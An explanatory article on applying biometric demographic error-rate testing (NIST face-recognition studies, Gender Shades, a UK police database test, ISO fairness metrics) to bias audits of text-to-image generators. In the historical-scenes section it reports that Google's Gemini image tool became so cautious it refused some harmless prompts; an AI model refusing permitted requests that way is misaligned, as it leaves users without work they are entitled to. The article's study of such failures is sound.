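# Using demographic error-rate testing from biometrics to audit bias in text-to-image generators

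## What an error rate needs, and what an image generator lacks

A text-to-image generator produces images from a written prompt. Someone who asks for "a photo of a nurse" gets back a person with an apparent gender, age and skin colour, though the prompt mentioned none of these. Over hundreds of such prompts, the people in the images may belong mostly to one group, or some groups may appear mainly in degrading roles, and auditors would like to measure this. One possible source of a method is biometrics, the automated recognition of people from bodily traits such as the face. Testers in that field have an established way to check for demographic bias. They run the system on photographs of people whose identity is on record, count its mistakes and compare error rates between groups.

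Demographic error-rate testing depends on being able to say what counts as a mistake. This is easy for face recognition because of how the systems work.

### From two photographs to a decision

Face recognition works by comparing images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of demographic effects from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the process. The software finds the face in an image and passes it to a neural network, usually trained on photographs labelled by identity. The network turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers related to the person's identity. It can do this for people who were not in its training data, as is usually the case. The system then compares the vectors of two images and produces a similarity score, on a scale that each vendor defines. If the score is at or above a threshold,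 the system declares a match. Otherwise, it declares a non-match.

Verification checks one new image against one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. Identification searches a whole database for matches to one image, which is how a visa office can look for people who apply under several names.

To test such a system, an examiner gives it pairs of images. A mated comparison uses two images of the same person, and a non-mated comparison uses images of two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that it wrongly accepts. For a threshold *t*:

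FMR(*t*) = non-mated comparisons scoring *t* or higher ÷ all non-mated comparisons

FNMR(*t*) = mated comparisons scoring below *t* ÷ all mated comparisons

If 10 of 10,000 non-mated comparisons reach the threshold, the FMR is 0.1%. A higher threshold would remove some of those 10 false matches but also reject more mated pairs, so neither error rate means much without the other. Most operators use one fixed threshold for everyone. If strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers from another, more of their pairs will reach the threshold, giving that group a higher FMR. A difference between groups in scores or error rates is called a demographic differential. Grother and colleagues found false positive rates that often differed between groups by a factor of ten or more.

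An examiner can calculate these rates only by knowing, from a source other than the system, which pairs are mated. The international biometrics vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a match as the outcome of a decision, and "mated" as a statement about where the images came from, based on non-biometric information such as an agency's file that ties two photographs to one visa applicant. People in the industry have often used "match" for both, according to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*. This confusion is serious because a tester who uses the system's own matches to decide which pairs are mated will find no errors. Ground truth is the general name for a correct answer that the tester has independently of the system and of any measuring tool.

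### Recognition and classification

Much of what the public knows about "biased face recognition" comes from tests of classification. Recognition compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, while classification assigns a single image to a category, such as male or female. Estimation produces a quantity, such as age. Grother and colleagues complain that two studies of gender classifiers had become standard evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. NIST has since split its own programme into one track for recognition and another for the analysis of faces, as its *Face Technology Evaluations* page explains. Hanaoka's (2025) slides in *FATE* sum up verification as "same person or not?" and age estimation as "how old?"

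This distinction matters for audits of generated images because a generated face usually belongs to nobody, so there is no identity to recognise. Auditors instead classify each face by apparent gender, race or age, either by eye or with software. The closest precedent for their work is therefore a study of classifiers.

That study is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and for a wide range of skin tones. Three annotators labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. The annotators based the gender labels on the politician's name, title, prefix (Mr or Ms) and photograph. In April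 and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers and broke down the errors by each combination of gender and skin type.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

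A vendor might have advertised the figures in the last column, but they do not show that darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the set, accounted for well over half of each classifier's errors. Poor photographs could have explained this, since the European portraits were generally sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, where image quality was comparable and skin tones varied widely, and found the same pattern.

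The paper's error rates do not fit its own definition of the term, which matters to anyone who reuses them. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that were really men's. For the South African portraits, the paper reports that Microsoft's classifier had a true positive rate of 100% on darker women, which would mean it missed none of them, yet it also says that all of the classifier's errors were darker women it misclassified. Two rows of the results seem to have been swapped. The percentages make sense as the share of each group that the classifier got wrong.

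The design of *Gender Shades* became a template. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes automated audits that label generated people by binary gender and six skin tones and then compare the groups. The categories were easy to reuse, but a generated face has no ground truth because there is no real person whose details can be looked up. The ground truth in *Gender Shades* was weaker than an identity record, since the annotators judged partly by appearance, but each portrait showed a real politician with a name and title that did not depend on the classifiers.

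### How a generator arrives at a person

Smith and colleagues describe the stages in which a generator works. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A large network, trained to approximate the distribution of a huge collection of images, uses those numbers to guide how a new image forms. In the common diffusion design, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. A decoder then expands the compressed result into a full picture. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Each picture is best thought of as one draw from a distribution that the prompt has narrowed. If the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, most draws will show men. The skew can also exceed that of the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a model that produced about 10% women for "engineer", although women made up 25% of its training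 images of engineers.

An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about demographic balance from one image. The auditor has to generate many images from the same prompt and look at the share of each demographic group.

The model may also receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. Some methods add a randomly chosen description, such as "female" or "Latino", when they detect a prompt that asks for a person without stating a demographic group. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), warns that automatic rewriting in commercial products can add details before the image is generated. The newsletter is weak evidence of what any particular company does today, but the possibility matters because an auditor who types "a photo of a doctor" into a consumer product is testing the model and any rewriting together, and may get a different result from the bare model.

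### Four requirements, and a photo of a doctor

An error rate needs four things:

1. a defined test item
2. a correct answer that the tester knows independently
3. a decision rule that turns the system's output into right or wrong
4. someone who bears the error

Face verification has an item (a pair of photographs), a correct answer (from the records) and a decision rule (the threshold). Grother and colleagues describe police-style investigations that lack a working rule because operators set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns, say, 50 candidates for a human to review. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match, is then 100% for every group and can't show any difference between them.

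Who is harmed by an error depends on how the system is used. A phone that fails to match its owner is a minor annoyance because the owner can try again, but one that matches a stranger is a security problem. In a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a missed match benefits the fraudster. Because the consequences differ, NIST reports the rates of false matches and missed matches separately.

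Suppose that 100 runs of the prompt "a photo of a doctor" give 70 pictures of men and 30 of women. The test item is clear enough, provided the auditor records the wording, the model version and the settings. There is also a decision rule, in that software or a person can label each face as male or female. But the auditor has no basis for marking any of the pictures as an error, because each one shows a doctor and the prompt didn't specify a gender.

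The skew is a property of the whole set, and measuring it requires choosing shares to compare it with. Smith and colleagues find two choices in the literature, equal shares for every group and the shares in real workforce statistics. In a country where 40% of doctors are women, the 30 women fall 20 short of the first target and 10 short of the second. A model that produced exactly 40 women would meet the second target but miss the first. The images can't show which target is right, and *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which proposes a measure for such comparisons, lists the choice of a suitable reference as an open problem. The auditor is therefore measuring the distance from a chosen target. That distance may be well worth knowing, but it is not an error rate, and calling it one hides the choice of target.

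If a prompt asks for "a photo of a female doctor", a picture of a man is plainly wrong. A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", has no correct answer for gender, and bias audits focus mostly on neutral prompts.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, think that for many groups the people depicted could not supply the correct answer, because the group's boundaries are contested, its view of itself changes, its members disagree about particular depictions, and it is unclear who should have the final say. They add that an accurate picture can still do harm. The argument is most convincing for images of culture, such as a wedding or a religious festival. It is weaker for counts of doctors, because workforce statistics exist and the difficulty is deciding whether a generator should reproduce them.

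### Harm without a wrong image

When no single picture is a mistake, the harm is usually described as representational, meaning that a group is harmed by how it is depicted, for example by being stereotyped, demeaned or omitted. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which is about language systems, separates what a system does from the effect it has on the world, such as strengthening a harmful social hierarchy. The distinction also holds for pictures, and it limits what an audit can find, because an auditor who examines images sees what the system does but has to infer the effect.

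An image generator can cause harm even when each picture is a fair response to its prompt. The Guardian reported in *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* that tens of requests to Google's image generator for "volunteer helps children in Africa" all but twice produced a white woman surrounded by Black children, with grass-roofed huts behind them in many of the pictures. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South probed generators for unsafe or harmful output, a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, reported that "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. White women do volunteer in Africa, and a North Indian wedding is an Indian wedding, so the harm comes from repeating these scenes and leaving others out.

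Some of the burden does fall on identifiable people. In the workshops reported in *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from minoritised cultures needed more attempts than others to get a representative image, if they got one at all. This is about the closest a generator comes to a phone failing to recognise its owner, because the user wanted a particular result, can tell they didn't get it, and has to try again. An auditor can count those attempts and compare them between groups.

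## How face recognition is tested for demographic differences

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the face recognition software in the UK's Police National Database. An officer submits a still image of an unknown person, and the software, made by Cognitec, returns the most similar faces on file. The Home Office commissioned the test to measure the software's accuracy for different demographic groups. The test followed the international standards for biometric testing.

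### People with a known identity and group

The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reused photographs of 401 people from a 2022 study for London's Metropolitan Police. The subjects, aged 12 to 76, came from agencies for actors and extras and from a group of police cadets under 18, and all had consented to further tests of this kind. They defined their own ethnicity and gender, which supplied the group labels. There were 168 White, 111 Black and 98 Asian subjects, with 24 in mixed or other groups. Each person had portraits in the style of a custody photograph, pictures from a phone and an ordinary camera, and selfies. The organisers knew who was in every picture, so they had ground truth for identity.

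A search through 401 people would be too easy, so the laboratory added about 180,000 filler images, real custody photographs of about 116,000 other people. It chose about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups. This balance matters because false matches mostly occur between people of the same group, so a group with more photographs on file has more chances of a false match.

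### Running the searches

The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the database held a custody-style portrait of the person in the search image. The share of these searches that return the right person is the true positive identification rate (TPIR). The laboratory also ran 3,914 non-mated searches after removing the person's portrait from the database, so any face returned above the threshold was a false positive. These searches give the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

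When the software could not process a photograph, the laboratory counted the search as returning nobody. Discarding such photographs would have made the software look more accurate than it was for any group whose faces it often failed to read. The subjects also included a pair of identical twins, whose similarity scores were in the range typical of two photographs of one person. The laboratory left comparisons between them out of the non-mated results.

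In verification tests, the examiner must also choose which strangers to pair. Random pairing produces many easy comparisons, such as an old man with a young woman. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave false positive rates about 100 times higher than random pairing. NIST therefore pairs demographically similar people when it compares groups. It also recommends running mated and non-mated comparisons in random order, so that the software can't infer from the sequence which pairs show the same person.

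### One threshold for everyone

Grother and colleagues call a difference between groups in similarity scores "differential performance". It has no consequences until an operator applies a threshold and some scores lead to wrong decisions. They call a resulting difference in error rates a "differential outcome". Suppose comparisons between strangers usually score around 0.4 in one group and 0.5 in another. A threshold of 0.95 may produce no false matches in either group, but a threshold of 0.6 will probably produce many more in the second group than in the first.

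These terms have since changed. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, presented a draft of the international standard that uses "differential performance" for differences in final results and "score differential" for differences in scores. Anyone comparing reports from before and after this change has to check which meaning applies.

Testers use one threshold for all groups because deployed systems do. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that a system usually has no way to reconfigure itself according to who is in the photograph. Many academic studies instead set a different threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false positive rate, and then compare false negatives. Grother and colleagues object that this hides the differences in false positives and misstates the false negative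 rates that people would experience.

In the British results, setting a separate threshold for each group would hide the difference in FPIR. To give Black and White subjects the same FPIR of 2.4%, an analyst would need a threshold of 0.75 for White subjects and one between 0.80 and 0.85 for Black subjects. The FPIRs would then be equal because the analyst had made them equal, and the TPIRs would describe a system with two thresholds, which no police officer uses.

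### What the British test found

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, so its accuracy on these searches could differ only slightly between groups. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for every group without a threshold, so differences in false positives appeared only once the National Physical Laboratory applied one.

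| Threshold | FPIR, Black subjects | FPIR, White subjects | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | about 137 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 39.4 |

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio drops from about 137 to 4.4 while the difference grows from 5.5 to 39.4 points. A police force could therefore truthfully report that the looser threshold cut the disparity by more than nine tenths or that it made the disparity about seven times as large, depending on which measure it used. Changing the cut-off in an audit of an image generator can have a similar effect.

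The largest ratio is the least reliable figure in the table. White subjects made up 168 of the 401 people, so they account for roughly 1,600 of the non-mated searches, and a rate of 0.04% corresponds to about one false positive among them. A second false positive would have roughly halved the ratio. The laboratory put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.1%, so the gap is not in doubt, but the true ratio at that match threshold is close to unknown.

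The average for Black subjects also hides a difference between women and men. At 0.80, the FPIR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian subjects, it was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. Reporting sex and ethnicity separately would have shown higher rates for women and for Black subjects, but not that Black men had few false positives.

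Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed false positives for everyone, but it opened a gap between groups in false negatives. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. At 0.80, all three figures had been between 98.7% and 99.4%. Testing only one threshold or measuring only one type of error would have missed one of the two problems.

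### Testing for chance

With 401 people, some differences will arise by chance. The laboratory compared the averages of two groups with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both groups vary equally, and the averages of three or more groups with analysis of variance. It counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

Searches using different photographs of the same person are not independent, because a system that fails on one is likely to fail on others. The laboratory's standard errors seem to allow for this. It reports a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the overall TPIR of 91.9%, whereas 3,513 independent searches would give about 0.5.

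The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons and says it did not need to, though this is debatable for one finding. The difference in TPIR between White and Black subjects at 0.90 has a p-value of 0.033, which is significant at the 5% level. The usual simple correction for three pairwise comparisons would lower the cutoff to 0.017, and the difference would no longer be significant. The difference in false positives between White subjects and the other two groups would easily remain significant.

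### When the laboratory calls a system equitable

The National Physical Laboratory gives three criteria, each of which appears to be enough by itself. A system counts as equitable if:

1. performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold
2. performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant
3. the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected, given the threshold and database in actual use

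The second criterion has a weakness in that a tester could pass a system by recruiting fewer people, because smaller tests detect fewer differences. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and White subjects had an FPIR of 0%, yet the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant with its sample. A test of several thousand people might have found a significant difference in the same software. The laboratory acknowledges that a smaller group of subjects would have made real differences harder to detect.

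The third criterion requires the examiner to identify who the error affects. In this kind of police search, a false match directly affects the person on file who is wrongly listed as a candidate and may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the search image. The laboratory therefore counted the wrongly returned candidates by demographic group.

The laboratory first assumed equal numbers of searches for each combination of sex and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. Next it reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, in which White men are by far the largest group. The share of Black women fell to 9% and that of White men rose to 29%. It concludes that who is searched for can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

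That conclusion correctly describes who is on the list, but it could mislead. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, Black women make up about 1% of people and White men about 69%. Black women's share of the list was therefore nine times their share of searches, while White men's was less than half of theirs. Changing the mix of searches changed which group appeared most often, but the software was just as uneven for each search. The calculation also assumes the balanced filler database, which a real police database is unlikely to resemble.

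NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the arithmetic behind such results. Let FMR*ᵢⱼ* be the rate at which people from groups *i* and *j* falsely match each other, *nⱼ* the number of people from group *j* in the database, and *pᵢ* the number of searches for people from group *i* who are not on file. When false matches are rare:

FPIR*ᵢ* ≈ the sum over all groups *j* of FMR*ᵢⱼ* × *nⱼ*

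False positives in searches for group *i* = *pᵢ* × FPIR*ᵢ*

NIST illustrates this with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and women and men never falsely match each other. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though the database contains fewer women. A thousand searches for each sex would therefore produce 200 false positives for women and 8 for men. If the operator instead searched for 1,000 women and 30,000 men, there would be 200 false positives for women and 240 for men, but each search for a woman would still be 25 times as likely to produce one.

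The formula applies to software that searches a database by comparing a photo with each entry separately. Some products use other methods, and a few of those keep the false positive rate steady however large the database grows. An examiner has to test these products with real searches.

### NIST's larger tests

In a 2019 NIST study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and photos taken at border crossings.

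To reach this scale, the study relied on weaker group labels. Only the mugshots had recorded race labels, which law enforcement officers had assigned, according to Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. For the other collections, the study used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

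False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters a great deal, though the study did not test that explanation.

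Photograph quality also affected the two errors differently. In the mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates. Better photography can therefore reduce false negatives and the gaps in them, but the gaps in false positives remained even in high-quality portraits.

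Some of the products tested were far better than others. A few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues refuse to average results across algorithms, which they compare to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An organisation normally runs one algorithm and needs to know how that one behaves.

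NIST has continued its testing, and by March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to its verification test, according to Biometric Update. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025, lists the best and worst group for each algorithm along with several summary measures. The false positive table covers five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It is based on pairs of high-quality portraits of different people with the same region of birth, age group and sex, compared at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

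The false negative table uses a stricter threshold, with an overall FMR of 0.00001, and compares airport photographs with portraits. The two tables therefore don't give both error rates for a group at the same threshold, although the 2019 study had said that reports should do so.

Some current products still show large demographic differences in false match rates. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, showed results for one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, two different men falsely matched in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Eastern Europe, and in about 1 in 1,550 if both were born in West Africa. For the same algorithm and threshold, NIST gives a rate of about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

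Unlike the British test, NIST's tests of database searches use an unbalanced database, as operational systems do. Its largest group has nearly nine times as many people as its smallest, so a group's measured FPIR reflects both the software and the number of similar people on file. NIST divides each group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the database to estimate the underlying FMR. This correction raises the error rate for West African women, of whom there were 10,675, relative to the rate for Eastern European women, of whom there were 27,994.

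### Reducing many groups to one number

Measuring two error rates for fifty groups produces 100 figures per product, and a buyer comparing products will want fewer. In 2022 NIST published a draft report on ways of summarising the differences between groups and asked for comments. The decline in bias since 2019 was hard to quantify, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

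The British FPIRs at a threshold of 0.75 show how the main measures work. They were 18.6% for Asian, 23.7% for Black and 2.4% for White subjects. Their arithmetic mean is 14.9%, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 10.2%.

- **Worst-to-best ratio:** highest rate ÷ lowest rate = 23.7 ÷ 2.4 = 9.9
- **Worst over geometric mean:** highest rate ÷ geometric mean = 23.7 ÷ 10.2 = 2.3
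- **Mean absolute log ratio:** the average, over all groups, of the absolute value of log₁₀(group's rate ÷ geometric mean) = 0.42
- **Gini coefficient:** [*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)] × [sum of absolute differences over all ordered pairs of groups ÷ (2 × *n*² × arithmetic mean)] = 0.48, where *n* is the number of groups

The first measure uses only the two extreme groups, so one unusual result can determine its value. The second compares the worst-off group with a typical level. The third uses every group, and a value of 0.42 means that groups typically lie a factor of about 2.6 above or below the geometric mean. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. The version above, from Howard and colleagues, corrects for small numbers of groups, but other versions do not, so an examiner should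 publish the formula along with the result.

Of these measures, only the Gini coefficient still works when a group's error rate is zero. At a threshold of 0.85, White subjects had no false positives, so the worst-to-best ratio would require dividing by zero. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any group's rate is zero, which rules out the second and third measures. Zero rates become more common as an examiner divides people into smaller groups, for instance by sex, age and ethnicity together.

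The Gini coefficient has a different fault. It ignores how common the errors are. In the mated searches at 0.75, the software missed 0.0% of Asian, 0.5% of Black and 0.9% of White subjects. The coefficient for these misses is about 0.64, higher than the 0.48 for false positives, even though the misses differ by less than one percentage point between groups and the false positives differ by 21. An examiner who publishes the coefficient without the error rates could lead readers to focus on the wrong error.

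Two further measures combine both kinds of error. Researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR):

FDR = 1 − [α × *A* + (1 − α) × *B*]

Here *A* is the largest difference in FMR between any two groups, *B* is the largest difference in FNMR, and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to false matches. The metric equals 1 when all groups have the same FMR and the same FNMR.

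Howard and colleagues tried this measure on 126 algorithms, using figures they copied by hand from NIST's 2019 study. They found that differences in FMR barely affect the score unless they are heavily weighted, because FMRs are much smaller than FNMRs. In one of their examples, the FNMR ranges from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups and the FMR from 0.001% to about 0.05%, a fifty-fold disparity. With equal weights, the FDR is about 0.97, and false matches contribute less than 1% of the shortfall from a perfect score. Across the 126 algorithms, false matches typically contributed half of the shortfall only when α reached 0.99. A buyer who set α at 0.5 to weight both errors equally would in effect be judging algorithms on false non-matches alone.

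A rival proposal from NIST, the Inequity Rate, multiplies the worst-to-best ratios for the two errors after raising each to the power of its weight. This solves the problem of scale, but the result has no upper limit, and it can't be calculated if any group has no errors of one kind. Howard and colleagues therefore proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

GARBE = α × Gini coefficient of the FMRs + (1 − α) × Gini coefficient of the FNMRs

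Lower values are better. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so the weight has roughly the effect a buyer would expect. However, GARBE, like the Gini coefficient, doesn't reflect the size of the errors, and the paper that introduced GARBE warns that a tester can also manipulate it by regrouping. For example, error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10 and reduces the coefficient to zero. The paper recommends stating the groups and their sizes with every result.

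A product can score perfectly on a measure of equality and still not work. Software that rejected every pair of photographs would be useless, but it would have an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 100% for every group. Howard and colleagues plotted GARBE against the overall FNMR and kept only the algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both measures, which left nine of the 126. The most accurate of these was also the least equal, so a buyer would still have to choose between accuracy and equality.

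### The international standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), standardized much of this practice. It covers ground truth for demographic variables, generating mated and non-mated comparisons, choosing a threshold, sample size and uncertainty. It also covers what to report, including the test population, the target application and the policy for managing the threshold. It gives difference and ratio measures for comparing two groups. For more than two, it gives the Gini coefficient and the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean of the rates. NIST describes both of these as mandatory under the standard.

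Vemury and Howard listed measures that merge the two kinds of error as deprecated in the 2022 draft, and the published standard includes them only in an annex that sets no requirements. This fits NIST's practice of reporting the two errors separately. A revision of the standard is already under way.

The ISO/IEC standard provides ways to measure demographic differences but sets no general limit on their size. In 2019, Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application, and suggested that any limit should depend on the consequences of errors in each use. The standard also applies only to recognition. Its introduction excludes the estimation of gender and age, the kind of judgement an auditor's labelling tool makes about a generated face.

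## Measuring errors where the correct image is known

An auditor's first job is to separate the questions about an image generator that have a correct answer from those that don't.

| Audit question | Example | Ground truth? | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the group that the prompt names? | "a female doctor" | Yes, from the prompt | Adherence errors by group |
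| Does the image fit the history that the prompt implies? | "the Founding Fathers of the United States" | Yes, where the historical record is clear | Factual errors by group |
| Does the system refuse a harmless request? | "a Persian family at dinner" | Yes, once people have judged the request harmless | Wrongful refusals by group |
| Does an edit keep the person in the user's photograph? | "put me in a business suit" | Yes, from the photograph | Changes of identity or race, and ignored edits, by group |
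| Whom does the system show when the prompt is neutral? | "a photo of a doctor" | No | Distance from a chosen reference distribution |
| Does the image demean a group? | "volunteer helps children in Africa" | No | People's judgements, including their disagreements |

The prompt is the most reliable ground truth, because anyone can read what the user asked for. Whether a request is harmless is a matter of judgement, so several people should decide this before the test, without knowing which requests the system refuses.

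### Prompts that name a group

An adherence error is a failure to show what the prompt explicitly asked for. To compare these errors between groups, an auditor writes one scene, changes only the group named in it, and generates the same number of images for each version.

Adherence error rate for group *g* = images that fail to show *g* ÷ all images requested with *g* named

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 1,831 sets of three prompts, which a language model wrote from published lists of stereotypes. The first prompt in each set leaves an attribute unspecified, as in "a mover helping with relocation". The second adds the stereotypical attribute (a man), and the third adds the opposite (a woman). The team generated three images per prompt with Alibaba's Qwen-Image model. A vision-language model, which was not given the requested attribute, then judged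 whether each image showed the stereotypical attribute, the opposite or neither.

The images from the open prompt reveal the model's default. Sorting the sets by the strength of that default gives these failure rates, as shares of images:

| Open-prompt images showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that failed | Opposite requests that failed | Opposite requests that produced the stereotype |
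|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 62.3% | 61.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 19.1% | 46.7% | 12.4% |
| All 3 | 2.7% | 46.5% | 31.0% |
| All sets | 28.0% | 51.9% | 16.7% |

Where the default was strongest, requests for the opposite failed 17 times as often as requests for the stereotype. A stronger default hardly changed how often requests for the opposite failed (46.7% and 46.5%), but more of the failed images showed the stereotype and fewer showed neither attribute. An auditor should report the two kinds of failure separately, because getting a man after asking for a woman is a different problem from getting a figure seen from behind.

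The high failure rates in the top row have another cause, which is that some attributes are hard to draw or see. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, both explicit requests succeeded in at most 12% of attempts, and the judge could not identify the attribute in most open-prompt images. An auditor should drop such attributes from an adherence test, because a correct image may be counted as a failure when nobody can recognise the attribute in it.

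Dai and colleagues also chose difficult prompts. Of 4,705 candidate sets, they kept the 1,831 for which Qwen-Image's open-prompt images leaned toward the stereotype, so the figures don't describe ordinary requests. The pattern still held on Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used in the selection. Where that model's default was strongest, 3.6% of stereotype requests and 62.2% of opposite requests failed.

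Many of the contrasts are between traits rather than demographic groups, so these are not yet demographic error rates. One set contrasts smart and dumb chess players, and another contrasts wealthy and homeless gentlemen. An auditor would need to keep only the sets that name groups and avoid averaging over all scenes. If a model fails to draw women as movers and men as nurses, both genders may have the same overall error rate. The difference appears only when the auditor separates scenes the model associates with the named group from scenes it doesn't.

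A picture can also contain the right people in the wrong roles. Smith and colleagues cite the prompt "boy feeding woman", which produced a woman feeding a boy. Counting the people in that image would not reveal the error.

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested ten actions in both directions, with 800 images from each of several models. Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, the models tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse. But they could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is just as odd. Malakouti and Kovashka infer that the common version of the scene overrides the rare one, and that rarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

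An auditor can borrow the design of Malakouti and Kovashka's benchmark, although it isn't about demographic groups. The test prompt might be "a woman carrying a man", and its reverse "a man carrying a woman". A third prompt, "a woman carrying a suitcase", would check that the model can draw a woman in the active role. The labelling tool needs narrow questions, such as who is holding whom, because Malakouti and Kovashka found that general scores of how well an image fits its prompt often missed the reversal.

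### Historical scenes

A prompt can determine who should appear in an image without naming a demographic group. Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported complaints about how the images depicted the race of historical figures. Gizmodo (2024) described outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to show white people.

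In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was wrong. The feature had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Auditors can use Raghavan's distinction between two kinds of prompt. Users may want variety when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but the image should match the request when they ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a particular historical setting. Google thus accepted that prompts of the second kind have a correct answer and that its product had got some of them wrong.

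*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of failure with 756 items. Each item names a historical event and a role in it, such as the delegates or the soldiers, and lists the dominant race or gender and all those that were present. A language model assigned these labels from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 items and judged about 93% of the labels correct, so the ground truth contains some errors.

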